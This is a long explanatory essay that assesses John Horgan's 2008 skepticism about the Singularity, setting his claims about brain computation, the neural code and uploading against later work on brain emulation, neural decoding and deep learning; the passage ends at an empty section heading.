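# John Horgan's 2008 Essay "The Consciousness Conundrum" and How Its Skepticism About the Singularity Held Up

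## What did Horgan argue in 2008?

*The Consciousness Conundrum* is an essay by the American science journalist John Horgan about the technological Singularity, the hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published it in June 2008 as part of a special report on the subject. Horgan used the term "singularitarians" for people who expected the Singularity within a few decades, and argued that they were counting on knowledge that nobody had. Computers were getting faster, much as the singularitarians had predicted, but neuroscientists could not explain how electrical signals in a brain become thoughts. Until they could, Horgan saw no prospect of moving a human mind into a computer.

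Horgan is a former staff writer at Scientific American and teaches science writing at the Stevens Institute of Technology, according to Scientific American's note on him. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special report, Glenn Zorpette described him as the author of *The Undiscovered Mind*, a book about how the mind resists explanation. Some of the essay's material on the brain comes from Horgan's 2004 Discover article, *The Myth of Mind Control*. In 2016 he revised the essay for Scientific American's blog network as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, changing some of the wording but keeping broadly the same argument.

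### Two ideas under one name

In 2008 the word "singularity" covered several different forecasts. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* launched the modern discussion, used it for a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Zorpette described a process that does not require copying a human brain. Engineers build a computer more intelligent than any human, that machine helps produce a better one, and each generation follows the last within weeks or days. The resulting supply of cheap intelligence then sets off explosive economic growth.

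Mind uploading, a separate idea, means transferring a particular person's mind from the brain to a computer. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers mentions two ways this might happen: gradually replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer.

Horgan treated the two ideas as one. In his account, the Singularity begins with "bionic brain boosting", implanted chips that improve people's perception, memory and intelligence, and ends with people abandoning their bodies to live as software. He had some reason to combine them, because the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, predicted that biological and nonbiological intelligence would merge and lead to "immortal software-based humans". But Zorpette pointed out in the same issue that other versions of the Singularity left out immortality. The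 difference matters for judging the essay now, because machines could surpass human intelligence without anyone being uploaded.

Horgan wrote that the merger would come no later than 2030, "according to Vinge". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that Kurzweil expected the Singularity around 2045 and a machine to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2029. By attaching Vinge's date to Kurzweil's scenario, Horgan made Kurzweil's forecast seem earlier than it was.

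### Ten quadrillion operations a second

In Horgan's account, the singularitarian case starts from a comparison between brains and computers. By his figures, an adult brain contains about 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. Chemical messengers carry the signal from one cell's axon to the next cell's dendrite across a tiny gap, the synapse. The signal that runs down the axon is an action potential, or spike, an electrical pulse of about a tenth of a volt that lasts about a millisecond. Spikes are highly uniform and do not fade even over an axon a metre long, so they look somewhat like the bits in a digital computer.

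If each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one operation, then a single multiplication gives the brain's speed:

10¹⁵ synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

That is ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan wrote that many singularitarians expected computers to exceed this rate within a decade or so and surpass human beings.

Horgan accepted the hardware forecast that, on current trends, some machine would exceed ten quadrillion operations a second within ten years. IBM's newest supercomputer at the time, Blue Gene/P, could in principle reach 3 quadrillion with 884,736 processors, although no customer had ordered one that large. Japan's K computer passed ten quadrillion less than three and a half years after the essay, reaching 10.51 quadrillion in TOP500's *November 2011* (2011), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines. The leader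 in November 2026, a Chinese machine named LineShine, ran at 2.198 quintillion according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), about 220 times the ten quadrillion in Horgan's essay.

The figure for the brain is much less secure than the figures for the machines. In his 2004 article, Horgan had assumed one spike a second at each synapse, which gave a total ten times lower. Kurzweil also used 10¹⁶, but in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he based the number on what it would take to simulate the function of every brain region. He estimated that simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second (10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² transactions a second × 10³ calculations per transaction). Horgan's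 description of the estimate as a plain count of spikes therefore does not match how Kurzweil, its most prominent user, derived it.

Horgan's main objection to the number came from Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University in England. Rose suspected that the brain also processes information at scales above and below the neuron, through genetic, hormonal and other mechanisms. If so, an estimate of the brain's capacity based on counting spikes could be off by many orders of magnitude.

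The most careful later treatment only partly supports Rose. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, neurons that fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second, and up to 100 arithmetic operations for each spike at each synapse. This gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a range that includes Horgan's figure. Carlsmith's best guess was that signalling processes other than spikes matter but do not add much to the total, because they tend to be slower, less precise in space or less common. But the science is unsettled, and Carlsmith mentions one detailed model of neurons that could raise the requirement to about 10²¹.

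### The missing software

A fast computer does nothing useful without a program, and Carlsmith notes that both Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec recognised this problem. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil called the software the more controversial half of his forecast. He said engineers would devise it "largely by understanding how the brain works". The abridged special report edited by Andy Ross, *The Singularity* (2008), outlines the plan. Within a couple of decades, scientists would reverse engineer the brain's software. They would first use its tricks to make computers smarter, and eventually extract each person's own software and load it into a machine.

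Horgan replied that the first stage of this plan had hardly begun. He called the missing software the neural code, which he defined in the 2016 version as the algorithms that turn spikes and other physiological processes into "perceptions, memories, meanings, intentions". He quoted Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory, on how a brain makes a conscious mind: "No one has the foggiest notion." Horgan then went through neuroscientists' many candidates for the code.

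The oldest is the rate code. In the 1930s the British physiologist Edgar Adrian found that a sensory neuron fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger, up to about 200 spikes a second. Later researchers found the same relation in many animals, including humans. Horgan thought the rate code was a crude way to send information, like communicating by humming at different pitches.

In a temporal code, both the number of spikes and their timing carry information. Horgan illustrated this with two strings, 010101 and 100011, an example the blogger Derek James praised in Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity*. If each digit stands for a short slice of time, with 1 for a spike and 0 for silence, both strings contain three spikes. They therefore mean the same thing under a rate code but can mean different things under a temporal code. Over six slices, a neuron that can vary only its spike count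 has seven possible messages (zero to six spikes), while one that can also vary the timing has 2⁶, or 64, of which 20 contain exactly three spikes. In a real brain, noise would blur some of these distinctions. Horgan cited a calculation by William Bialek, a biophysicist at Princeton, that temporal coding would bring the brain close to the Shannon limit, the most information that a given physical system can carry in theory.

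Some neuroscientists suspected that temporal codes predominate in the prefrontal cortex and other areas involved in decisions, where neurons fire on average only once or twice a second, so a rate code could carry little information. James found this misleading because it suggests that spike timing belongs to mysterious, higher forms of thought. Barn owls use spike timing to locate prey, and this process is well understood. Sound reaches the nearer ear first, so neurons on that side fire slightly earlier, and the owl uses the difference to tell where the sound came from.

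A population code spreads the message over many neurons. Gerald Edelman, another Nobel laureate, proposed neural Darwinism, in which groups of neurons that represent different memories (dog, cat, weasel, rat) compete until the one that best matches the input wins. In a related scheme, synchronous oscillation, many neurons fire at the same rate and at the same moment. In 1990, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed that oscillations at 40 cycles a second play a key part in consciousness.

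At the other extreme, a single neuron might stand for a single person or thing. Neuroscientists had long mocked this as the "grandmother cell" hypothesis, but Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found something close to it in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Horgan described one neuron that fired only when the patient saw Bill Clinton, whether in a line drawing, a presidential portrait or a group photograph. If one cell can be that selective, it does much more than a transistor, which is another reason not to equate spikes with computer operations.

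Koch drew a discouraging conclusion from this variety, telling Horgan that there might be "no universal principle" of neural coding beyond the fact that brains are adaptable and invent "new codes as necessary". James objected that this does not support Horgan's conclusion, because a brain without one universal code can still work by regular principles. The alternatives, he argued, are that it works at random, which he called nonsensical, or that its principles are too complex for anyone to grasp, which he called merely pessimistic. The objection seems right, since one neuron can use a rate code for pressure on the skin while another uses timing for sound, and researchers can study each. But James gave no reason to think that they would finish this work by 2030, and Horgan needed only the claim that they would not.

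Horgan also used the word "code" ambiguously, for both how spikes carry signals and what those signals mean to a particular person. Theodore Berger, an engineer at the University of Southern California, distinguished the two when Horgan interviewed him in 2004. Berger was building chips to imitate the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. The chips were meant to reproduce how a patch of tissue changes inputs into outputs, which he said was very different from being able to identify a memory of someone's grandmother in a series of impulses.

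### Getting in and out of the brain

Even a complete theory of the neural code would be of little use for bionic merger or uploading without a way to read and write the code. In 2008 the only precise instrument for this was the electrode, which surgeons had to insert through holes in the skull at the risk of infection and brain damage. Electrodes also tend to lose contact with the cells around them. Horgan had reported that in an array of 100, perhaps half would be touching a neuron at any moment. In Horgan's *The Bionic Age Begins* (2005), Berger called the lack of a lasting connection "the big showstopper" and blamed it on corrosion, scar tissue, and the movement and death of brain cells. The same article mentions arrays of 500 or more electrodes. An array of 500 would have one electrode for about every 200 million of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

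Horgan did report progress on brain interfaces. Engineers at Caltech and elsewhere had made hollow electrodes that could deliver growth factors or neurotransmitters to the surrounding tissue, and other groups were testing optical devices and genetic switches to turn neurons on and off. Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute expected such tools to make it possible to record from every neuron in a volume of tissue. Horgan thought this work could lead to better prostheses for people with damaged nervous systems. The singularitarians conceded that existing interfaces were inadequate and put their hopes in nanobots, microscopic robots that would enter the brain, record its activity and adjust its synapses. Nobody had built such robots in 2008, so this part of the plan depended on a second technology that did not yet exist.

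### Rose's red bus

The last obstacle in the essay is the variation among individual brains. Edelman told Horgan that every brain is unique and constantly changing, so the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice. Experiments by Bruce McNaughton of the University of Arizona, which Horgan had described in 2004, supported at least part of this. McNaughton recorded from the hippocampus of rats as they ran through a maze. Once a rat had learned the route, its neurons fired in the same pattern on every run. But other rats had different patterns in the same maze, and a rat's own pattern changed when McNaughton moved the maze to another room. He doubted that anyone could compile a dictionary of human memories from neural signals, and a dictionary for one person would be useless for another.

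Rose made the point with a thought experiment, which Horgan retells in the 2016 version. Rose imagined a "cerebroscope", a machine that records everything that happens in a brain, at every scale and in real time, and supposed that it recorded his brain as he watched a red bus come down the street. He thought scientists could not work out from the recording what he was feeling, because his response depends on his whole past, including a day in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over. They would need his "entire neural and hormonal life history", a record of his experiences, and knowledge of the society around him, since he would feel differently about buses if terrorists had just attacked one. Horgan concluded that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable", and too complicated for anyone to extract and move to another medium.

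The thought experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Rose asks whether an observer could interpret a brain, while uploading by scanning requires copying one. If the childhood scare still affects Rose, it presumably does so through physical traces in his brain today, and a complete enough copy would include those traces whether or not anyone could interpret them.

Horgan's side can reasonably reply, though, by building on Rose's earlier point about scale. No practical scan would capture everything, so its designers would have to decide whether only the wiring matters or also the strength of each synapse, the hormones, and the state of the genes in each cell. To decide that, they would need to understand a good deal about how the brain works. Ignorance of the neural code is therefore a serious practical obstacle to uploading, but the red bus example does not show that uploading is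 impossible in principle.

### Forecasts and polemic

Horgan ended by calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and he borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. He understood the longing for transcendence, but he wanted scientists and engineers to work on poverty, climate change, nuclear proliferation and other pressing problems instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". James found it insulting to suggest that research on the brain and on thinking machines distracts anyone from real problems. The comparison with religion concerns why people believe in the singularity, so it doesn't show that they are wrong. For example, Kurzweil's wish to live forever is a good reason to check his arithmetic, but it isn't evidence of an error.

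Other parts of the essay can be tested against evidence. The claim that nobody will upload a mind by 2030 can be checked in that year. The claim about electrodes depends on how many neurons an implant can reach and for how long. Knowledge of the neural code is a matter of degree, but researchers can measure how much they can decode from a brain and test whether a decoder built for one person works for another. If Rose's suspicion about hormones and genes is right, a simulation that includes only neurons, synapses and spikes should fail to behave like the brain it copies. Claims that a mind is "irreducible" or "inexplicable" are harder to test, because a failure to explain it so far would not show that nobody ever could.

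The essay has less on machine intelligence. Horgan recalled that Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted half a century earlier that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation, and he quoted Minsky's admission that this had not happened. The rest of his case depended on the neural code. In 2004 he had written that solving it could allow people "to program computers with human capabilities", and Kurzweil also expected the software for intelligent machines to come largely from studying the brain. They disagreed about how soon neuroscientists would provide it. If engineers could find the software some other way, the state of neuroscience in 2008 would be little help in predicting when intelligent machines would arrive.

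## Has neuroscience cracked the neural code or come close to uploading a mind?

Neuroscience has done neither. Neuroscientists can now turn some human brain activity into words, and they have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain. But they still have no general account of how neural activity carries meaning, and nobody has built a computer copy of an animal's whole brain that behaves like the original, even for a worm with about 300 neurons.

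*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest survey of the field, distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which does it through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

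Emulating a brain requires three capabilities. Researchers must record activity in a living brain to learn how its neurons respond. They must also map its wiring, which means killing the animal, slicing the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, imaging them, and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. The finished map is called a connectome. Finally, they must write equations for the neurons, connect them according to the map, and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.

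### From worm to human

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the survey's project lead.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Cost per neuron mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 50% | All, in several individuals | $16,500 for the first map (1986) |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About $100 |
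| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Top third of the brain, at single-cell resolution | All | About $100 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million, or about 1% | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain, only partly proofread | About $1,000 for proofreading alone |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain, mostly not proofread | Must fall to $0.01 for a $1 billion map |

The recording column overstates the field's progress, because most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active, and the glow is too slow to show individual spikes in many neurons. The zebrafish recordings capture about one image a second, while some of the fish's neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second in bursts. If spike timing carries information, as several of the candidate codes in Horgan's essay assume, these recordings miss that information. A newer method,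 voltage imaging, has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, but so far in only one fish.

Working models are further behind. The most complete worm model includes 136 of the animal's neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical. In the mouse, the Allen Institute for Brain Science has modelled a piece of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, most of them highly simplified. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. Schons explains that they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

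Horgan's complaint about electrodes holds up only in part. Arrays of 96 electrodes have worked in people for several years, so the lack of a lasting connection is no longer the "showstopper" that Berger described in 2005. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and its first three users had spent more than 4,900 hours with it by the time of the survey, although some threads pulled out of one user's brain. The implant still has only one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

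### Why a map of a fly is not a fly

The fruit fly offers the best test of how much a connectome can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the finished map of the fly's brain into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses on the map, and used the predicted chemical messenger to decide whether the connection excites or inhibits. They tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming, and it showed that one class of taste neuron suppresses feeding.

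That is a striking success for a model based on wiring alone, but the test covered two well-studied circuits in an otherwise silent brain. The model's neurons never fire spontaneously. The model also leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, and most of the chemical signals that change how neurons respond.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, showed how these omissions limit the simulation. They applied Shiu's settings, unchanged, to a connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They then stimulated 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and scored the results by criteria written in advance. Seven pathways passed outright. A signal generally got through if the pathway supplied at least 2% of its target's input.

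Some of the failures point to specific missing measurements. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fiber triggers the escape jump partly through an electrical connection, which the map does not include. The mapped chemical synapses supply only 0.5% of the next neuron's input. In the model, that neuron stayed silent until the researchers added the electrical connection by hand. The model's response to smells, by contrast, was too strong. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which take part in learning about smells. In the model it activated 68%, two different odours produced nearly the same pattern, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped strength.

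Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body and linked it to the senses and legs with two fixed rules. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached only 18%. So the wiring matters for this behaviour, though it does not determine everything.

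Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found that such comparisons can depend on properties nobody has measured. A connectome does not show how excitable a neuron is or how quickly its synapses change, so modellers have to choose these values, and they often adjust them until the real wiring works. In a model of odour learning, one part of the real wiring scored 0.09 higher on memory than a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only values consistent with data from living flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower. At the mix of active cells that brain imaging implies, the real-wiring model did not learn, which is a fault in the model, since flies do. Other conclusions held in every test, including that a stable sense of direction requires the fly's actual compass wiring.

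These gaps help explain the reaction, recounted by Carboncopies, when the start-up Eon Systems announced in early March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that when the virtual fly touched sugar, for example, Eon's program activated taste neurons in Shiu's brain model and ran the model for 15 milliseconds. The program then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and passed a command such as "feed" or "turn left" to software that could already move the body. A short script of rules could have produced much the same video.

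Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to make it walk. If a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk, realistic walking is no evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that its creation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

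The worm provides the clearest support for Steven Rose's suspicion that brains depend on more than spikes and synapses. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. When they stimulated single neurons and measured the response in others, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from what researchers would predict from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to chemicals that travel outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, a class of such chemicals, and no worm simulation includes them. Rose was right that these signals matter, at least in worms, but nobody knows how many of them an emulation would need.

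### Cheaper maps, and a proposal to start with the worm

The optimists accept most of this but reply that the missing data are getting cheaper to collect. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool from Google Research, cuts the human work about 80-fold. If that held for a whole brain, the cost of correction would fall to between $90 million and $260 million.

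Two other techniques could help. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer to swell brain tissue up to twentyfold, making synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, so each has a distinct colour code that software can follow. Schons thinks that with all three advances, a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human map would still cost about $86 billion.

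Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or zebrafish larva in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute gave similar forecasts in May 2026, but one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 survey, so its estimate is not independent. Even these optimists do not expect a human emulation by 2030, the date Horgan attributed to the singularitarians.

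Cheap maps would not solve the problem of recording neural activity. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single active cells only down to about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. Anyone emulating a mammal would have to infer what its neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative, though much of his timetable depends on it.

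*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes learning how to make that inference in the worm, where researchers can measure nearly everything. Existing worm data come from different animals, which makes it hard to relate one animal's activity to another's wiring or molecules. Boyden and Körding would stimulate neurons one at a time, record how the rest respond, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same worm. They would test the resulting model by changing it, such as by removing an ion channel, and checking whether a worm with the same change behaves as predicted.

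This plan is sensible because it would show which details matter before anyone spends billions on a mouse brain, but it has two weaknesses. First, a crawling worm bends so much that software loses track of its neurons, and the best recordings of moving worms capture less than a third of them. Second, only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to produce spikes, while most use graded voltages, so even a perfect worm emulation might reveal little about how spikes carry information in a human brain.

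### Reading words from a brain

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers would combine data from many individuals. A generic emulation would not satisfy anyone hoping to upload themselves. Rose argued that each brain has its own history, and there is strong evidence of individuality even in simple animals. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, and genetically identical flies keep individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, for days.

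Studies that decode human brain activity test a narrower claim, that signals from one brain are useless for interpreting another. Part of the code can apparently be studied cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings from three surgical patients in which single neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded selectively to word meanings, and their responses varied with the sentence. In five other patients, 272 neurons signalled a word's sounds before the person spoke it.

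The most accurate decoders read attempted speech. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech hard to understand. After 30 minutes of training data, the system correctly identified 99.6% of his words from a 50-word vocabulary. With another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% on a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it later sustained 97.5% over more than eight months. The study had only one participant, so it could not test whether a decoder trained on one person works for another.

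Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three people each listened to stories for 16 hours in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow. A language model proposed phrases, and the decoder kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the scan. The output gave the gist of new stories rather than the exact words, and was closer to the real text than expected by chance at 72 to 82% of time points. A decoder trained on other people did barely better than chance, much as Rose and McNaughton would have expected.

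Two years later, Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, largely removed that obstacle. They used roughly an hour of scans to align a new person's brain activity with that of people who had already trained a decoder. The transferred decoder produced text related in meaning to the stories the new person heard, even when the alignment used only silent films. Different brains therefore organise meaning similarly enough to translate between them, and McNaughton was too pessimistic on this point.

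None of this comes close to extracting a mind. The decoders learn statistical links between brain signals and words but don't explain how neurons produce meaning. They read what a person is hearing or trying to say at that moment, and the fMRI decoder fails if the person deliberately thinks about something else. A future version might detect that Rose was watching a red bus. Finding the childhood scare behind his unease would require reading a memory he was not recalling, which none of these studies attempted.

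### What would the copy feel?

Science has not settled whether a faithful emulation of a human brain, if someone built one, would be conscious. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete says that transferring consciousness could be possible. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff objects that even a complete map of the brain's interactions would not easily explain why we feel anything. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral fellow in Fiete's laboratory, points out that researchers have no theory good enough for them to trust any measurement of consciousness.

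In a 2025 Nature paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories against each other. Global workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex is central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts act on one another as a whole, which its proponents locate mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment and each theory's predictions.

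The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time, and measured their brain activity with fMRI, magnetic sensors or implanted electrodes. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried only some of the details people saw. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Activity there lasted as long as the image, but the researchers did not find sustained synchrony.

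Each theory therefore got some predictions right and failed on others that its supporters had accepted beforehand. The dispute had already turned bitter in 2023, after the consortium first presented its results. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter that year calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the predictions tested, which concerned brain areas, do not follow from the theory's core ideas. Supporters of the theory rejected the label.

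The disagreement matters for uploading because the theories differ on whether a digital copy of a brain would be conscious. If consciousness depends on how a brain broadcasts information, a program that does the same could be conscious. Leading proponents of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure, and that an ordinary computer would have almost none even while running a perfect emulation of a human brain.

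## How did AI advance without the neural code?

Engineers found a way to create software for intelligence without first understanding the brain. They write a general learning procedure, run it on large amounts of data, and keep the resulting program. Horgan's case against intelligent machines rests on the undefended premise that engineers must copy this software from the brain.

Horgan's argument is that a fast computer needs a program to be intelligent, the only such program is in the brain, and nobody can read it, so fast computers will remain unintelligent. The conclusion follows if the brain does hold the only program. That premise is true by definition for mind uploading, because moving Steven Rose's mind into a computer requires Rose's mind. But a machine can recognise cats or prove theorems with any program that works, even one unlike anything in a human brain.

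### A premise that Kurzweil largely shared

Kurzweil had made much the same assumption. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he accepted that very fast computers would not necessarily bring human intelligence. He looked to a "grand project" to reverse engineer the brain, which he compared to the Human Genome Project. In an interview with the management writer Tom Peters, he said without the software "we'll just have very fast calculators". His 2005 book has a chapter on getting the software of human intelligence from the brain, and in the prologue he makes the forecast depend on people's ability "to access our own source code".

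Kurzweil did not think engineers had to copy every neuron. One of his main examples in *The Singularity Is Near* was engineer Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, which reproduced what each brain region does to a sound without simulating individual cells. Watts used the model to improve speech recognition, and it could pick out one speaker among several. Kurzweil also noted that working AI systems already combined several techniques, so he did not treat the brain as the only source of ideas.

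Horgan therefore had good reason to doubt Kurzweil's timetable if most of the software was to come from neuroscience, because neuroscientists were nowhere near supplying it. But his criticism applied to only one route to machine intelligence, and computer scientists were already using another in 2008.

### How a network gets its program

Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers. An artificial neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero:

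output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The inputs (x₁, x₂ and so on) may be the brightness of pixels in a photograph or the outputs of the previous layer. The term b is another adjustable number. Engineers decide how many neurons to use and how to connect the layers. They start with random weights, so the network's output is meaningless at first.

They also need a measure of error. Suppose they feed in a photograph of a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.4. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The error is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

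The computer then works out the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. It moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If the gradient is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02 and the error on this photograph falls by about 0.004. Testing weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each. An algorithm called backpropagation instead works backwards through the layers and finds all the gradients in a single pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. After millions of these small corrections, the random weights have become a useful program.

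Language models learn in the same way, but their task is to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Engineers measure how much probability the network gives to the one that actually comes next. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Engineers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a computer verifies as correct.

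No one needs to know at any stage what the finished program will be. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explains that designers choose the general architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, while the network's internal mechanisms emerge during training. For instance, researchers found a neuron in one kind of image network that detected cars partly by using signals from other neurons that detected wheels underneath, although nobody had programmed in the fact that cars have wheels.

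### Telling cats from dogs

An example from Horgan's essay shows how much AI has advanced since then. He wrote that the world's most powerful computers lacked a toddler's common sense and could not tell cats from dogs unless someone "explicitly and painstakingly programmed" them to do so. He attributed this admission to Marvin Minsky.

Some computer security researchers relied on the same weakness. *Asirra*, a 2007 paper by Elson, Douceur and colleagues, described a test for keeping automated programs off websites. The user had to find all the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs, drawn from the pet-adoption site Petfinder's collection of three million. People could do this in under 30 seconds. The designers expected computers to fail almost every time, "barring a major advance in machine vision".

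In October 2008, four months after Horgan's essay, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center presented a program that did much better, in *Machine learning attacks against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*. Golle chose which colour and texture features to measure, and the program learned from labelled photographs how to use them to tell cats from dogs. It classified 82.7% of photographs correctly. To pass the test it had to get all 12 right, which it did about one time in ten (0.827¹² ≈ 0.10).

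According to BigDATAwire (2013), Golle's result was still the state of the art five years later, when the data-science site Kaggle held a contest to see whether deep learning could beat it. The contest ended in early 2014. The winner, Pierre Sermanet, used a deep network and got 98.9% of the photographs right.

| | Correct per photograph | Chance of passing the 12-photograph test |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
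| Asirra designers' estimate for machine vision, 2007 | About 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle's program, 2008 | 82.7% | 10.3% |
| Kaggle winner, 2014 | 98.9% | About 88% |
| People | About 99.97% | 99.6% |

Some of these figures are calculations that treat mistakes on different photographs as independent. The 60% accuracy, for example, is calculated from the designers' figure of 0.2%, which Golle gives.

Horgan's claim was already doubtful in 2008, because Golle had not written any rules for recognising a cat. But Golle had to decide that colour and texture mattered, so a person still supplied part of the solution. A deep network learns which features to use as well as how to combine them. People still do painstaking work, but much of it is labelling photographs. Horgan left out the passage about cats and dogs when he revised the essay for Scientific American in 2016.

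He was hardly alone in underestimating machine learning. The Asirra designers staked a security system on the same belief, and they knew the field.

### What faster computers contributed

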